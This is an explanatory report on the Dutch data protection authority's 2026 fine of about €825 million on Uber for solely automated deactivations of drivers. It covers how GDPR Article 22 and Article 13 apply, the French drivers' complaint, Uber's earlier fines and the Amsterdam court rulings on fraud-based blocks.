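# The €825 million Dutch fine on Uber for automated decisions about drivers

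## The fine and the law behind it

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarized the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, the AP found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts, some temporarily and some permanently, without human involvement, and that Uber had told drivers too little about it. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's Reuters report of 21 August, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966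 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and calls the amount disproportionate. It has appealed, and no court has yet ruled.

### What the GDPR covers and whom it binds

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has applied since May 2018. It covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable living person, as long as a computer does at least part of the work or the information is kept in a structured filing system. It does not cover household use, national security, or the work of police and prosecutors. Its definition of "processing" includes collecting, storing, consulting, combining and deleting data. For a driver on a ride-hailing app, personal data include the location trace of every trip, passengers' star ratings, the record of cancelled rides and any fraud warning on the account. These definitions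 do not depend on an employment contract, so a self-employed driver has the same rights under the regulation as an employee.

Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. A "processor", such as a hosting firm, handles data on the controller's behalf. A platform that sets a minimum rating, chooses the data that feed it and decides what happens to drivers who fall below it is a controller, even if it buys the software from a supplier. Several companies can also be joint controllers, and a person may then exercise GDPR rights against each of them, whatever the companies have agreed among themselves. In this case the AP fined two companies, Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and Uber Technologies Inc. in San Francisco, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL).

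### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by machine alone. In a hypothetical case, a platform keeps a running average of each driver's passenger ratings. When the average drops below 4.5 out of 5, a program switches off the account and sends the driver a standard message. No employee looks at the case before or after.

Article 22(1) gives everyone "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) explain how EU regulators read these terms. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the EDPB replaced it in 2018. Its guidelines do not bind courts, and since 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union has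 ruled on some of the same terms.

The GDPR does not define a decision, though according to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) a decision "may include a measure". Switching off a driver's account is clearly a decision. It is less clear whether a program makes a decision when it only puts the driver's name on a list for staff to look into. The Working Party treats such a listing as a recommendation, and if a person then reviews it and considers other factors before deciding, the decision is no longer solely automated.

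Companies have most reason to test the word "solely" in Article 22, because adding a person to the process looks like an easy way to avoid the rule. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. Suppose the invented platform hires someone who approves several hundred blocks an hour by pressing the same button. On the regulators' reading, those decisions remain solely automated. If the employee opens the file, finds that a string of one-star ratings came from passengers caught in the same traffic jam, and can leave the account running, Article 22 no longer applies, although the rest of the GDPR does. The guidelines also advise controllers to record how much human involvement there is and at what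 stage, which is prudent because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate their compliance.

The third condition is that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. In the Working Party's view, cancelling a contract is a legal effect, and so is refusing a social benefit that the law grants. The guidelines give no exact threshold for "similarly significant" effects, but they point to decisions that affect someone's finances or deny them an employment opportunity, and to effects that are prolonged or permanent. A permanent block on the invented driver clearly meets this condition. A one-hour block is much more open to argument than one of several weeks. The CNIL reports that the AP considered both temporary and permanent deactivations by Uber to affect drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account cannot give rides or earn revenue from them.

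An older dispute concerns whether the "right" in Article 22(1) is a general prohibition or only a right to object. The Article 29 Working Party read it as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything. Under the other reading, a company could automate freely until somebody complained, and the invented platform would be in breach only towards drivers who had objected. The Working Party's main textual argument comes from recital 71, under which such decision-making "should be allowed" in certain listed situations. That wording would make little sense if the practice were already generally lawful. The Working Party also argued that a prohibition protects people automatically, which matters when they may not know that a machine made the decision. The plain wording of the clause supports the right-to-object reading, but the AP treated it as a prohibition, and the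 EDPB summary describes Uber as having violated that prohibition.

Article 22(2) lists three exceptions, and the controller needs only one. They apply if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

A platform would naturally rely on the contract exception, but the Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. A large volume of cases can sometimes be enough to make it necessary. In the guidelines' example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without first using software to discard the irrelevant ones. The invented platform would have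 to show something comparable, which looks difficult if only a few dozen drivers a month fall below 4.5, because a small team could read their files.

Recital 71 lists fraud monitoring, and the security and reliability of a service, as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. It does not create a fourth exception for companies dealing with fraud, so a platform relying on this route has to name an EU or national law that applies to it and authorises the decision.

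Explicit consent is also difficult to rely on. Under European Union rules, consent must be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Any assessment of whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. Drivers who must consent in order to work have little choice, while those who could withdraw consent would presumably do so just before their rating fell below 4.5.

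A controller that relies on the exception for contract or consent must still provide safeguards under Article 22(3). At a minimum, a person must be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. The human who intervenes must again be able to change the result, and the Working Party expects a thorough assessment that includes any new information from the driver. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not contain that right, and a recital can guide how an article is read but does not impose duties by itself.

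Uber's written statement, quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), mentions both human reviews and the opportunity for drivers to appeal, which have different legal effects. A real human review before the block would take the decision out of Article 22(1). A chance to appeal afterwards is a safeguard under 22(3), and on the regulators' reading it helps only a company that already has an exception under 22(2). If the invented platform has no exception, adding an appeal form to its standard message does not make the block lawful.

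Article 22(4) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, religious belief or trade union membership, health data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if one of the ordinary exceptions applies, safeguards are in place, and either the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Star ratings do not count as sensitive data. If the invented platform also compared a selfie with a stored photograph at the start of each shift and blocked drivers whose faces did not match, it would be using biometric data and would have to meet the stricter rules.

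### Why a simple threshold is enough

The program in the invented case uses no machine learning and only compares two numbers, which a spreadsheet could do. The European Union's legislators deliberately made the rules broad enough to cover such programs. Recital 15 calls for protection that is "technologically neutral", so that nobody can escape the rules by changing technique. Article 22 applies according to whether a person took a real part in the decision and how seriously the outcome affects someone. A simple rule applied without human involvement can therefore breach the article, while a very complex model can fall outside it if a competent employee weighs its output and then decides. Whether the company calls its system AI makes no difference in either case.

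Profiling is different from automated decision-making, though Article 22 mentions it and people often confuse the two. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability, behaviour or movements. The Article 29 Working Party illustrates the difference with speed cameras. A system that issues a fine purely on the camera's evidence makes an automated decision, but it does not necessarily profile anyone. If it also tracked a motorist's habits over time and set the amount accordingly, the decision would be based on profiling. Profiling can also occur without an automated decision, as when a bank's computer scores a mortgage applicant and an employee makes the decision. Averaging a driver's ratings to judge the quality of their work looks like profiling, and the invented platform then makes an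 automated decision as well.

### What drivers should know in advance

The second provision in the case is Article 13, which lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them. Under Article 13(2)(f), a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 must disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 14 sets a matching duty for data obtained from someone else, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

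For information to be "meaningful", the Article 29 Working Party asks companies to explain the criteria behind a decision simply, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons, and suggests giving real examples of what might happen. Companies do not have to disclose the source code, but the Working Party does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to explain. The invented platform's system would be easy to explain. The platform could tell drivers when they sign up that software averages their ratings over a stated number of trips, and that an average below 4.5 switches off their account, so they receive no rides. A driver could not guess any of this from a line in the privacy notice about using data "to maintain the quality of our service".

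This duty is separate from the prohibition. To comply with both, a platform must have a valid exception under Article 22 and disclose its threshold under Article 13. The AP found that Uber had committed both kinds of infringement.

### How a French complaint reached a Dutch regulator

According to the EDPB, 171 French drivers made the complaints behind the case. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, submitted them to the CNIL. The fine came from the Netherlands because of a procedure called the one-stop shop.

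Each national regulator normally enforces the GDPR on its own territory. When a company processes data across borders, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority, and the company deals with that regulator alone. The main establishment is usually the company's place of central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses the data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the AP became the lead authority. Another regulator can ask to keep a complaint that concerns only its own country, but the lead authority has three weeks to decide whether to take the case anyway.

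Other regulators still have a say if they are "concerned", meaning that the company has an establishment in their country, the processing substantially affects people living there, or they have received a complaint. The group can be large. In an earlier Uber case about transfers of drivers' data to the United States, the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber* lists all but seven national authorities as concerned. The exceptions include the authorities of Bulgaria, Iceland and Luxembourg.

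The lead authority has to share the relevant information with this group and send it a draft decision. The others then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must clearly show what risk the draft poses to people's fundamental rights. They can object to the finding on whether the company broke the law or to the action the lead authority proposes. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it does not, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month. After two months without a decision, a simple majority is enough. The EDPB's ruling binds all the authorities involved. If nobody objects to the draft, every concerned authority is taken to have agreed to it and is bound by it.

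The procedure involves other countries' regulators in the lead authority's decision, which helps to explain why such cases take years. The CNIL says it worked with the AP on the checks, the analysis of the evidence and the examination of the draft decision. After the AP adopted its decision, the CNIL was responsible for informing the French drivers of the outcome because it had received the complaint.

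## Blocked drivers and the French complaint, 2018 to 2024

To drive for Uber in the EU, a person signs a contract with Uber B.V., opens an account in the driver app and accepts conditions that Uber can change on its own. Once online, the driver can accept, refuse or ignore ride requests from passengers nearby. The AP described these arrangements in its *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), which fined Uber for sending drivers' data to the United States. The decision also listed reasons Uber could block a driver, including breaking the rules, fraud, unacceptable behaviour, dangerous driving and, formerly, a low average rating. The August 2026 fine concerns blocks for suspected fraud and for low ratings.

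### How the software blocked accounts

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how passengers rated them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade-press account of the AP's statement. When the software flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. It looked for behavior such as needless detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete, according to Sterling. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without a human review.

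Both examples depend on a guess about the driver's intentions. An app can record that a car left the shortest route, or that a driver accepted a ride and never reached the passenger, but not why. The road may have been closed, or the passenger may have asked for a stop. A driver may abandon a pick-up because nobody answers the phone. An employee looking at the file could ask the driver what happened before blocking the account. The regulators' public summaries do not give the software's rule, so it is unclear how long a detour or how many abandoned trips would trigger a block.

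Some of the app's automatic responses were much milder. The app logged out drivers who ignored three ride requests in a row, but the AP noted that they kept access to the platform's other functions. If drivers could log straight back in, the logout would probably fall short of the "similarly significant" effect that Article 22 requires.

Drivers could be blocked for low passenger ratings. After each ride, the app asks the passenger to score the driver from 1 to 5. The AP wrote in 2024 that an average below 4.5 could formerly lead to exclusion from the platform, the same figure used in the invented example that explained Article 22 earlier. It cited a numbered paragraph of a document, apparently a court judgment, whose name it withheld from the published text. The figure is therefore good evidence of Uber's rule, but not of how the software applied it in each case. According to the EDPB summary,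 low ratings led first to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. Uber denies automating the permanent deactivations.

A driver whose ratings are mostly five stars can still fall below a threshold of 4.5. If a driver receives only five-star and one-star ratings, the average is 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is the share of one-star ratings, so it drops below 4.5 when more than one passenger in eight gives one star. Four-star ratings also lower the average. If half the passengers give four stars and the other half five, the average is exactly 4.5, even though every passenger may have thought the ride was good.

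The number of ratings in the average also matters. Three one-star ratings among 20 bring a driver with otherwise perfect ratings down to 4.4, while the same three among 200 leave the average at 4.94. A short averaging period reflects a real decline in service sooner, but it also makes a bad week riskier for the driver.

Ratings affected drivers' work even when they were well above 4.5. Uber sorted drivers into classes such as Gold, Platinum and Diamond, which gave them privileges on rides that could be profitable. To qualify, according to the AP, a driver needed a rating of 4.85, had to accept at least 85% of requests and could cancel no more than 4%. Uber also ran a points system that counted towards the class. A driver who receives only five-star and one-star ratings falls below 4.85 if more than about one in 27 is a one-star rating.

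### Errors and lost income

A blocked driver loses all income from Uber while the block lasts, whether or not the block was correct. In its written defence in the data transfer case, Uber stated that drivers depend on what they earn through the app for their daily living. The AP used this statement as evidence of a "hierarchical working relationship" between Uber and the drivers. The statement is general and does not show what any particular driver lost. A driver suspended for a few hours loses far less than one who is permanently deactivated, and a driver who also works for a taxi firm or another platform still has other income.

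It is much harder to say how often Uber blocked drivers by mistake. PPC Land points out that the AP has not published the number of drivers affected, and neither the EDPB summary nor the CNIL's notice gives an error rate. Uber's figure of 126 drivers covers only deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021, and it does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. The AP did not need an error rate to find an infringement, because a platform can breach Article 22 even by blocking a driver who cheated.

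Even without such figures, we can see why errors could be common. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 drivers cheat, and that fraud software catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the honest drivers. It would flag 198 honest drivers along with the 90 cheats, and if each flag led to a block, more than two thirds of the blocks would be mistaken. These numbers are invented, and Uber's software may have been far more accurate. But when few drivers cheat, even a low rate of false alarms can make most blocks wrong, which is a good reason to have someone check each flag.

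Ratings raise a different problem, because the software can correctly average unfair scores. Suppose a driver would average 4.6 if everyone rated only the ride, but one passenger in eight takes off a star because of the driver's accent. The average falls to about 4.48, which is below the threshold. The regulators' summaries report no test of whether passengers rated some groups of drivers lower than others, so the case does not establish that this happened at Uber. It also does not establish that a reviewer would have caught it, because someone who sees only the stars has no more information about passengers' motives than the software has.

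PersonalData.io, a Swiss association that helps people obtain their data from digital platforms, makes a stronger claim about the blocks in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). It says its research found automated deactivation "without warning or any opportunity for them to appeal". Uber maintains that its policies allowed drivers to dispute suspensions. The press release does not specify how many drivers the association studied or how it tested the claim. The association also has a stake in the outcome, since it helped the drivers and is preparing a compensation claim. The AP's findings support it on automation and the lack of adequate information, but the public summaries do not establish whether drivers could appeal.

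### Drivers ask for their data

Drivers who want to challenge a block need to know what the platform has recorded about them. The association PersonalData.io had been looking into Uber's use of drivers' data since 2017, according to *Rapport de transparence de Uber selon demande d'accès du chauffeur professionnel* (Lemoine, Pidoux and Gursky, 2024), a working paper it helped to produce. It supported at least 19 drivers in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland. By the paper's account, drivers in 2018 did not know they had a right to their data, and Uber offered no simple way to ask for it. The association found a form on Uber's site and used it to send a standard letter requesting access.

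The paper follows one driver, its co-author Guillaume Lemoine, who worked in the canton of Geneva from 2017 to 2022. Lemoine obtained one set of files through an access request in 2020 and another from Uber's download portal in 2022. The researchers compared these with what the driver could see in the app and on Uber's website. They also used location data from the navigation app Waze and, for another driver, from Apple. They wanted to find out how far a driver had travelled in a given period, how the driver's revenue compared with Uber's, and how long the driver waited between rides.

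Uber's files were a poor basis for answering them. Some important data covered only a month, and some categories were undefined. The multiplier that raises fares at busy times appeared in the app but not in the file. To calculate the earnings from a single trip, Lemoine had to combine several files and work out missing values. Lemoine and colleagues also found that passengers received more types of data than drivers.

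This evidence is detailed, but it comes from a former driver and an association that campaigns on the subject. It covers only one account, so it cannot show how often Uber blocked people by mistake. Geneva is also outside the EU, although the researchers relied on the GDPR as well as Swiss law. Still, the files show why a driver might struggle to contest a block even after Uber had answered a data request, because checking a suspicious trip or a falling average requires complete records that the driver can read.

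According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), the French drivers also wanted their data to support claims in the French labour courts that they were really employees. They sought records of when they were connected and disconnected, where they had driven, and what passengers and the platform had said about their work. Records of log-ins and routes can show how closely a company directs someone's work. The drivers' lawyer, Jérôme Giusti, described the complaint as, to his knowledge, the first large action in Europe by platform workers under the GDPR.

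### From the LDH to the AP

On 12 June 2020, the CNIL received the LDH's complaint on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined during the case, bringing the total to 172, according to the AP. The LDH sent a supplement on 29 September 2020, and the CNIL passed it to the AP on 11 January 2021. On 16 April the AP told Uber in writing that it had opened an investigation.

PersonalData.io's press release dates the complaint to 2019, but the AP's exact date is more reliable, and the LDH also gives the year as 2020. The CNIL wrote in August 2026 that the LDH had supplemented the complaint in 2021. The CNIL may have used the date when it sent the September supplement to the Netherlands, or the LDH may have added more material later. A later addition would fit the change in how the CNIL described the case. *UBER* (2024), its notice on the €10 million fine, mentions only drivers' difficulties in exercising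 their rights. Its 2026 notice lists three subjects: information, data transfers, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers temporarily or permanently.

The number of complainants also varies between sources. The AP's decisions of 2023 and 2024 and the LDH give 172, while the EDPB summary of the 2026 decision gives 171. PersonalData.io also gives 171, counting Brahim Ben Ali, who led the drivers' movement, and 170 others. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, gives 170, and the CNIL says "more than 170". None of them explains the difference. One driver may have withdrawn, or somebody may have miscounted, but the legal findings don't depend on the exact number.

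These figures count people who joined a complaint on several subjects, not blocked drivers, and the public documents do not show how many of them had lost access to their accounts. The infringements also affected far more drivers than those who complained. When the AP assessed how Uber informed drivers and answered their requests, for instance, it counted about 120,000 Uber drivers active in Europe.

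The AP dealt with the complaint in parts. Its investigators finished a report on information and access in June 2022 and sent Uber another on data transfers in April 2023. Each report led to a separate fine. The AP did not decide on blocked accounts until August 2026.

### The €10 million fine for poor information

The AP had fined Uber once before, imposing €600,000 in 2018 for reporting a data breach late, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. That case was unrelated to the drivers' complaint. The AP imposed the first fine arising from the complaint in its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), dated 11 December 2023. The decision concerned how Uber informed drivers about their data and handled their requests, and contained no finding about blocked accounts.

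To reach the request form in the app, a driver had to open the menu, go through "Help", "Account and app issues" and "Legal concerns", and then complete further steps and a login. Uber replied that the GDPR sets no maximum number of clicks, that phone screens are small, and that an average driver who uses the menu every day could find the form even after six clicks. The AP accepted that layered menus can be useful, but objected to the combination of many steps and labels that gave drivers little reason to look there. It found that Uber had not made it easy enough for drivers to use their rights. Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by introducing a clearly named Privacy Center.

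Drivers who did get their data received CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. Spreadsheet programs in France and the Netherlands often treat a comma as a decimal sign, so the files may open as a jumble of text. Uber argued that CSV is a universal format, better suited to analysis than PDF, and that drivers could look up how to open it. The AP objected only to the lack of instructions, not to the format.

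Uber also supplied 26 pages of notes explaining the data, but only in English until June 2022. In its defence, it pointed out that French drivers must take a licensing exam that tests English at A2, an elementary level. The AP replied that a candidate could pass with only 4 of 20 English questions right by doing better in other subjects. Even someone who read English at A2 level could not be expected to follow long notes on telematics and device data.

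The remaining breaches were in the privacy statement. Uber gave only general information about how long it kept data, did not name the countries it sent the data to, and did not expressly mention the right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. Uber argued that listing every retention period would add tens or even hundreds of pages, and that naming all 72 countries where it offered its app would not help anyone. The AP accepted that Uber could give criteria instead of retention periods, but found "as long as necessary" too vague to count as a criterion because a driver could not work out a period from it.

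The AP treated the privacy statement and the handling of requests as separate infringements and fined Uber €5 million for each. It rated their seriousness as "low" because Uber had given drivers some of the required information, many drivers would have been able to open the files or read English, and the AP had seen no substantial damage. Each fine was 0.42% of the legal maximum, which was €1.19 billion based on Uber's 2022 turnover.

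An Uber spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *Netherlands' AP fines ride sharing company 10M euro* (2024), said that Uber had fixed a small number of "low impact" issues and that the AP had dismissed the vast majority of the drivers' claims as unfounded. The AP rated the issues similarly. The claim about dismissals is harder to check, because the decision starts from five breaches in the investigators' report, all of which the AP upheld at least in part. Uber still contested the fine.

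### The €290 million fine for transfers to the United States

In its September 2020 supplement, the LDH argued that Uber's legal position was unclear after a Court of Justice judgment that July. The judgment, known as *Schrems II*, struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which many companies sent personal data from the EU to the United States. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, a set of contract terms approved by the European Commission, if they added enough protection where it was needed.

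Uber kept its drivers' data on servers that its American parent company ran in the United States. The agreement between the parent and Uber B.V. contained standard clauses until Uber removed them on 6 August 2021. According to the AP, Uber had no replacement until 27 November 2023, when it certified under a new EU-US framework. The CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) gives 21 November, when Uber appeared on the framework's list. The AP found that Uber had transferred drivers' data for more than two years without the safeguards that Article 44 of the GDPR requires. The data included locations, photographs, payment records and ratings. Depending on the country's rules, it also included identity documents, criminal records and health data.

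Uber's main defence was that the transfer rules did not apply. Both companies were already bound by the GDPR as joint controllers, so Uber considered a second layer of protection for data moving between them pointless. It also denied that there had been a transfer, arguing that drivers' phones sent data straight to the American servers and Uber B.V. exported nothing. The AP answered that European regulators have great difficulty enforcing the GDPR against a company in the United States, where intelligence services can obtain data under local law. The transfer rules exist partly to make up for that. The AP also found a structural exchange of data between the two companies, and held Uber B.V. responsible for the drivers' data along with its parent.

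When the Commission issued new standard clauses in June 2021, it indicated in the introductory text that they were not meant for recipients already subject to the GDPR. Uber said it had removed its old clauses in good faith for this reason, and that no suitable ones existed for its situation. The AP concluded that Uber still had to have a valid basis for sending data to the United States, since the law and the court's earlier judgments made that requirement foreseeable.

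As a fallback, Uber relied on exceptions for transfers necessary for a contract. It argued that it could not offer rides without processing a driver's location, and that its central computer systems were essential to the service. Staff had to handle only about 25 data requests a month by hand. The AP rejected this too, because the transfers were structural and it did not consider them necessary.

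This time the AP rated the infringement as "high" in seriousness. The €290 million fine is about 21% of the maximum, which was €1.369 billion, or 4% of Uber's 2023 turnover. Under the European guidelines on fines, the starting amount for a highly serious infringement is between 20% and 100% of the maximum, so the fine is near the bottom of that range. The AP gave weight to the sensitive data, the length of the infringement and the drivers' dependence on Uber. It also considered the processing riskier because Uber evaluated personal aspects of drivers and made decisions about them. Uber has contested this fine as well.

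## The Amsterdam court cases over blocked drivers, 2020 to 2023

Four months after the CNIL received the French complaint, another group of drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam. They worked in Britain and Portugal, and Uber had permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. The British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) brought the case with support from Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps platform workers obtain their data. It was a civil lawsuit, so the judges relied on what the drivers and Uber submitted, whereas the AP could investigate for itself.

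Drivers brought two separate lawsuits against Uber over blocked accounts. Four drivers sued in October 2020 and lost on the main point in March 2021, but three of them won on appeal in April 2023. In the other lawsuit, six drivers won in February 2021 because Uber did not appear in court. Drivers also sued Uber for access to their data, and the courts ruled on that claim alongside the four drivers' case.

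### What Uber told the drivers

The four drivers came from London, Birmingham and Lisbon, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. All denied fraud, and nobody had reported the allegations to the police. The union said Uber had never shown them its evidence or let them appeal. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes two of the accusations. In one case, Uber's systems had detected irregular trips that the company associated with fraud. In the other, Uber accused the driver of installing software to manipulate the app.

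Each driver received a message that Uber had deactivated the account for fraudulent activity, with no possibility of reactivation. *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the fullest account of these messages. It numbers the drivers from 1 to 4 but does not match the numbers to the accusations. Only driver 3's message described the alleged behaviour that had led to the block.

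Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that its operational risk team then decided whether to end the contract. The drivers' case depended on what the team actually did between the software's warning and the final message. Uber maintained from the start that humans had intervened, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020).

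Abdifatah Abdalla was one of the six drivers in the other lawsuit. Uber's app had reported that two devices tried to open Abdalla's account from different places in London, according to ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm*. Abdalla denied fraud and said the dismissal message gave no reason more specific than "fraudulent activity". London's transport regulator also received a report about the dismissal, which put Abdalla's licence at risk.

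Two log-ins from different places could mean that a driver had lent the account to somebody else, which would be a serious safety problem for passengers. They could also come from a second phone the driver had left at home. The software's warning was justified, but somebody needed to find out which explanation was right before Uber ended the driver's contract.

### The default judgment of February 2021

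The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the six drivers on 24 February 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415). In the part of the order reproduced by Zwenneblog (2022), the court declared that Uber's decisions about the alleged fraud, the end of the contracts and the permanent deactivations were solely automated. It gave Uber one week from service of the judgment to reverse the deactivations, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay. Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* reports that Uber also had to pay the six drivers more than €100,000 in total.

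This judgment has limited value as a precedent because Uber did not appear, so the court never tested the drivers' account against Uber's. When a defendant fails to appear, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it considers the claim unlawful or unfounded. Uber said that it had not known about the case and that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, and that he had warned Uber before suing. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes both explanations and Uber's promise to contest the judgment.

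It is unclear how that challenge ended. The judgment is therefore weak evidence of whether Uber's staff reviewed the software's warnings, even if the six drivers were right about what happened to them.

News of the default judgment came out only in April, after the same court had ruled for Uber in the four drivers' case. This helps explain why some accounts confuse the two rulings. UK Human Rights Blog, for example, treats them as one case and dates the default judgment to 14 April.

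### Why the district court ruled for Uber

The court ruled in the four drivers' case on 11 March 2021. The judgment's number is apparently ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1018, although WageIndicator's *March 2021* lists it as 1019. This time Uber defended itself, telling the court that a specialised risk team investigated possible fraud and that Uber permanently deactivated a driver only if two team members agreed. According to van Helden's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021), the court considered this human intervention meaningful.

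The court accepted Uber's explanation of how the team worked without independently establishing that it was true. Under Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers claimed that Uber's decisions were automated, but *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that they did not contest this explanation. The court therefore found no solely automated decision.

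Because the court had found no decision of the kind that Article 22 covers, it also refused the drivers' request under Article 15 for meaningful information about the logic of the fraud software. Their request for personal data was more successful, since that right does not depend on automation. According to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, published by the union ADCU, the court ordered Uber to reveal the data behind the dismissals of two drivers.

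Gellert and colleagues, three legal scholars at Radboud University, thought the case straightforward at the time because a whole team had made the decisions. But a court cannot tell from a team's existence whether its members check the software's results or just approve them. Requiring two people to agree adds little protection if both look only at the software's warning and assume it is correct.

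The district court seems to have treated the initial temporary block differently from the permanent one. The evidence is a passage in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the later appeal, that contradicts the rest of the summary. According to this passage, every case involved meaningful human intervention and the automated decision had no legal effect. The passage probably repeats the district court's conclusions. If so, the district court accepted that software alone had made some decision, most likely the temporary block, but did not think it serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

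In the data-access case, the same court looked at how Uber's software matched drivers with passengers. It held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Drivers had sued Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, at the same time. One of Ola's systems automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The court found that these deductions did affect drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria.

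### Why the appeal court disagreed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments, two against Uber and one against Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary that cites the deactivation judgment's numbered paragraphs, lists that judgment as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793. WageIndicator gives it the number 796, which the commentary uses for the data-access case.

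By then the drivers were arguing that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their cases. Uber again relied on its risk team in Kraków. It said that team members investigated each warning by hand and followed internal protocols. These required them to look beyond the software's information for facts that could confirm fraud or rule it out. This would count as meaningful human review if team members did so and could reject the software's suspicion.

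The court accepted that Uber had described a review procedure, but not that it had made a difference for drivers 1, 2 and 4. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint, a British taxi trade publication, reports that the staff's qualifications were also unclear. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Turner, a barrister, 2023).

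Uber might have answered this by showing cases in which the team called a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, listened to the explanation and decided whether to restore the account. WageIndicator reports that the court had no examples or figures for such cases. A company with a working review process should be able to produce some, even if it has to remove drivers' names.

Driver 3 lost on this point because Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver in person before the permanent deactivation. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. It did not need to decide whether driver 3 had committed fraud.

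An interview with the driver is useful but imperfect evidence of a careful review. An employee could interview a driver and ignore the answers, or overturn a false accusation using trip records alone. In these cases, though, Uber gave the court little else to show that its reviewers had really weighed the evidence.

The court also found that Uber had profiled drivers 1, 2 and 4. The software used data about them to analyse or predict their performance at work, reliability and behaviour, and Uber did not sufficiently dispute this. The breach of Article 22 did not depend on this finding.

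The effect on the drivers was easier to establish. The court found that losing the ability to offer rides through the app affected them considerably, and that the termination of their contracts was a legal effect. Either effect alone would have met the third condition of Article 22. Both findings concern permanent deactivation, so they do not settle whether a temporary block of a few hours or days would meet the condition.

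The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about the evidence. The district court accepted Uber's uncontested account as proven. The appeal court wanted Uber to show what its employees had contributed in each driver's case, and Uber did so for only one of the four.

### What Uber had to disclose

Drivers 1, 2 and 4 were now entitled to information about the automated decisions. Uber had to tell them which factors its system considered and how much weight it gave each at an aggregate level. A driver accused of faking trips might learn that the system gave most weight to the route and much less to cancellations, but not necessarily the exact score at which the software raised a warning.

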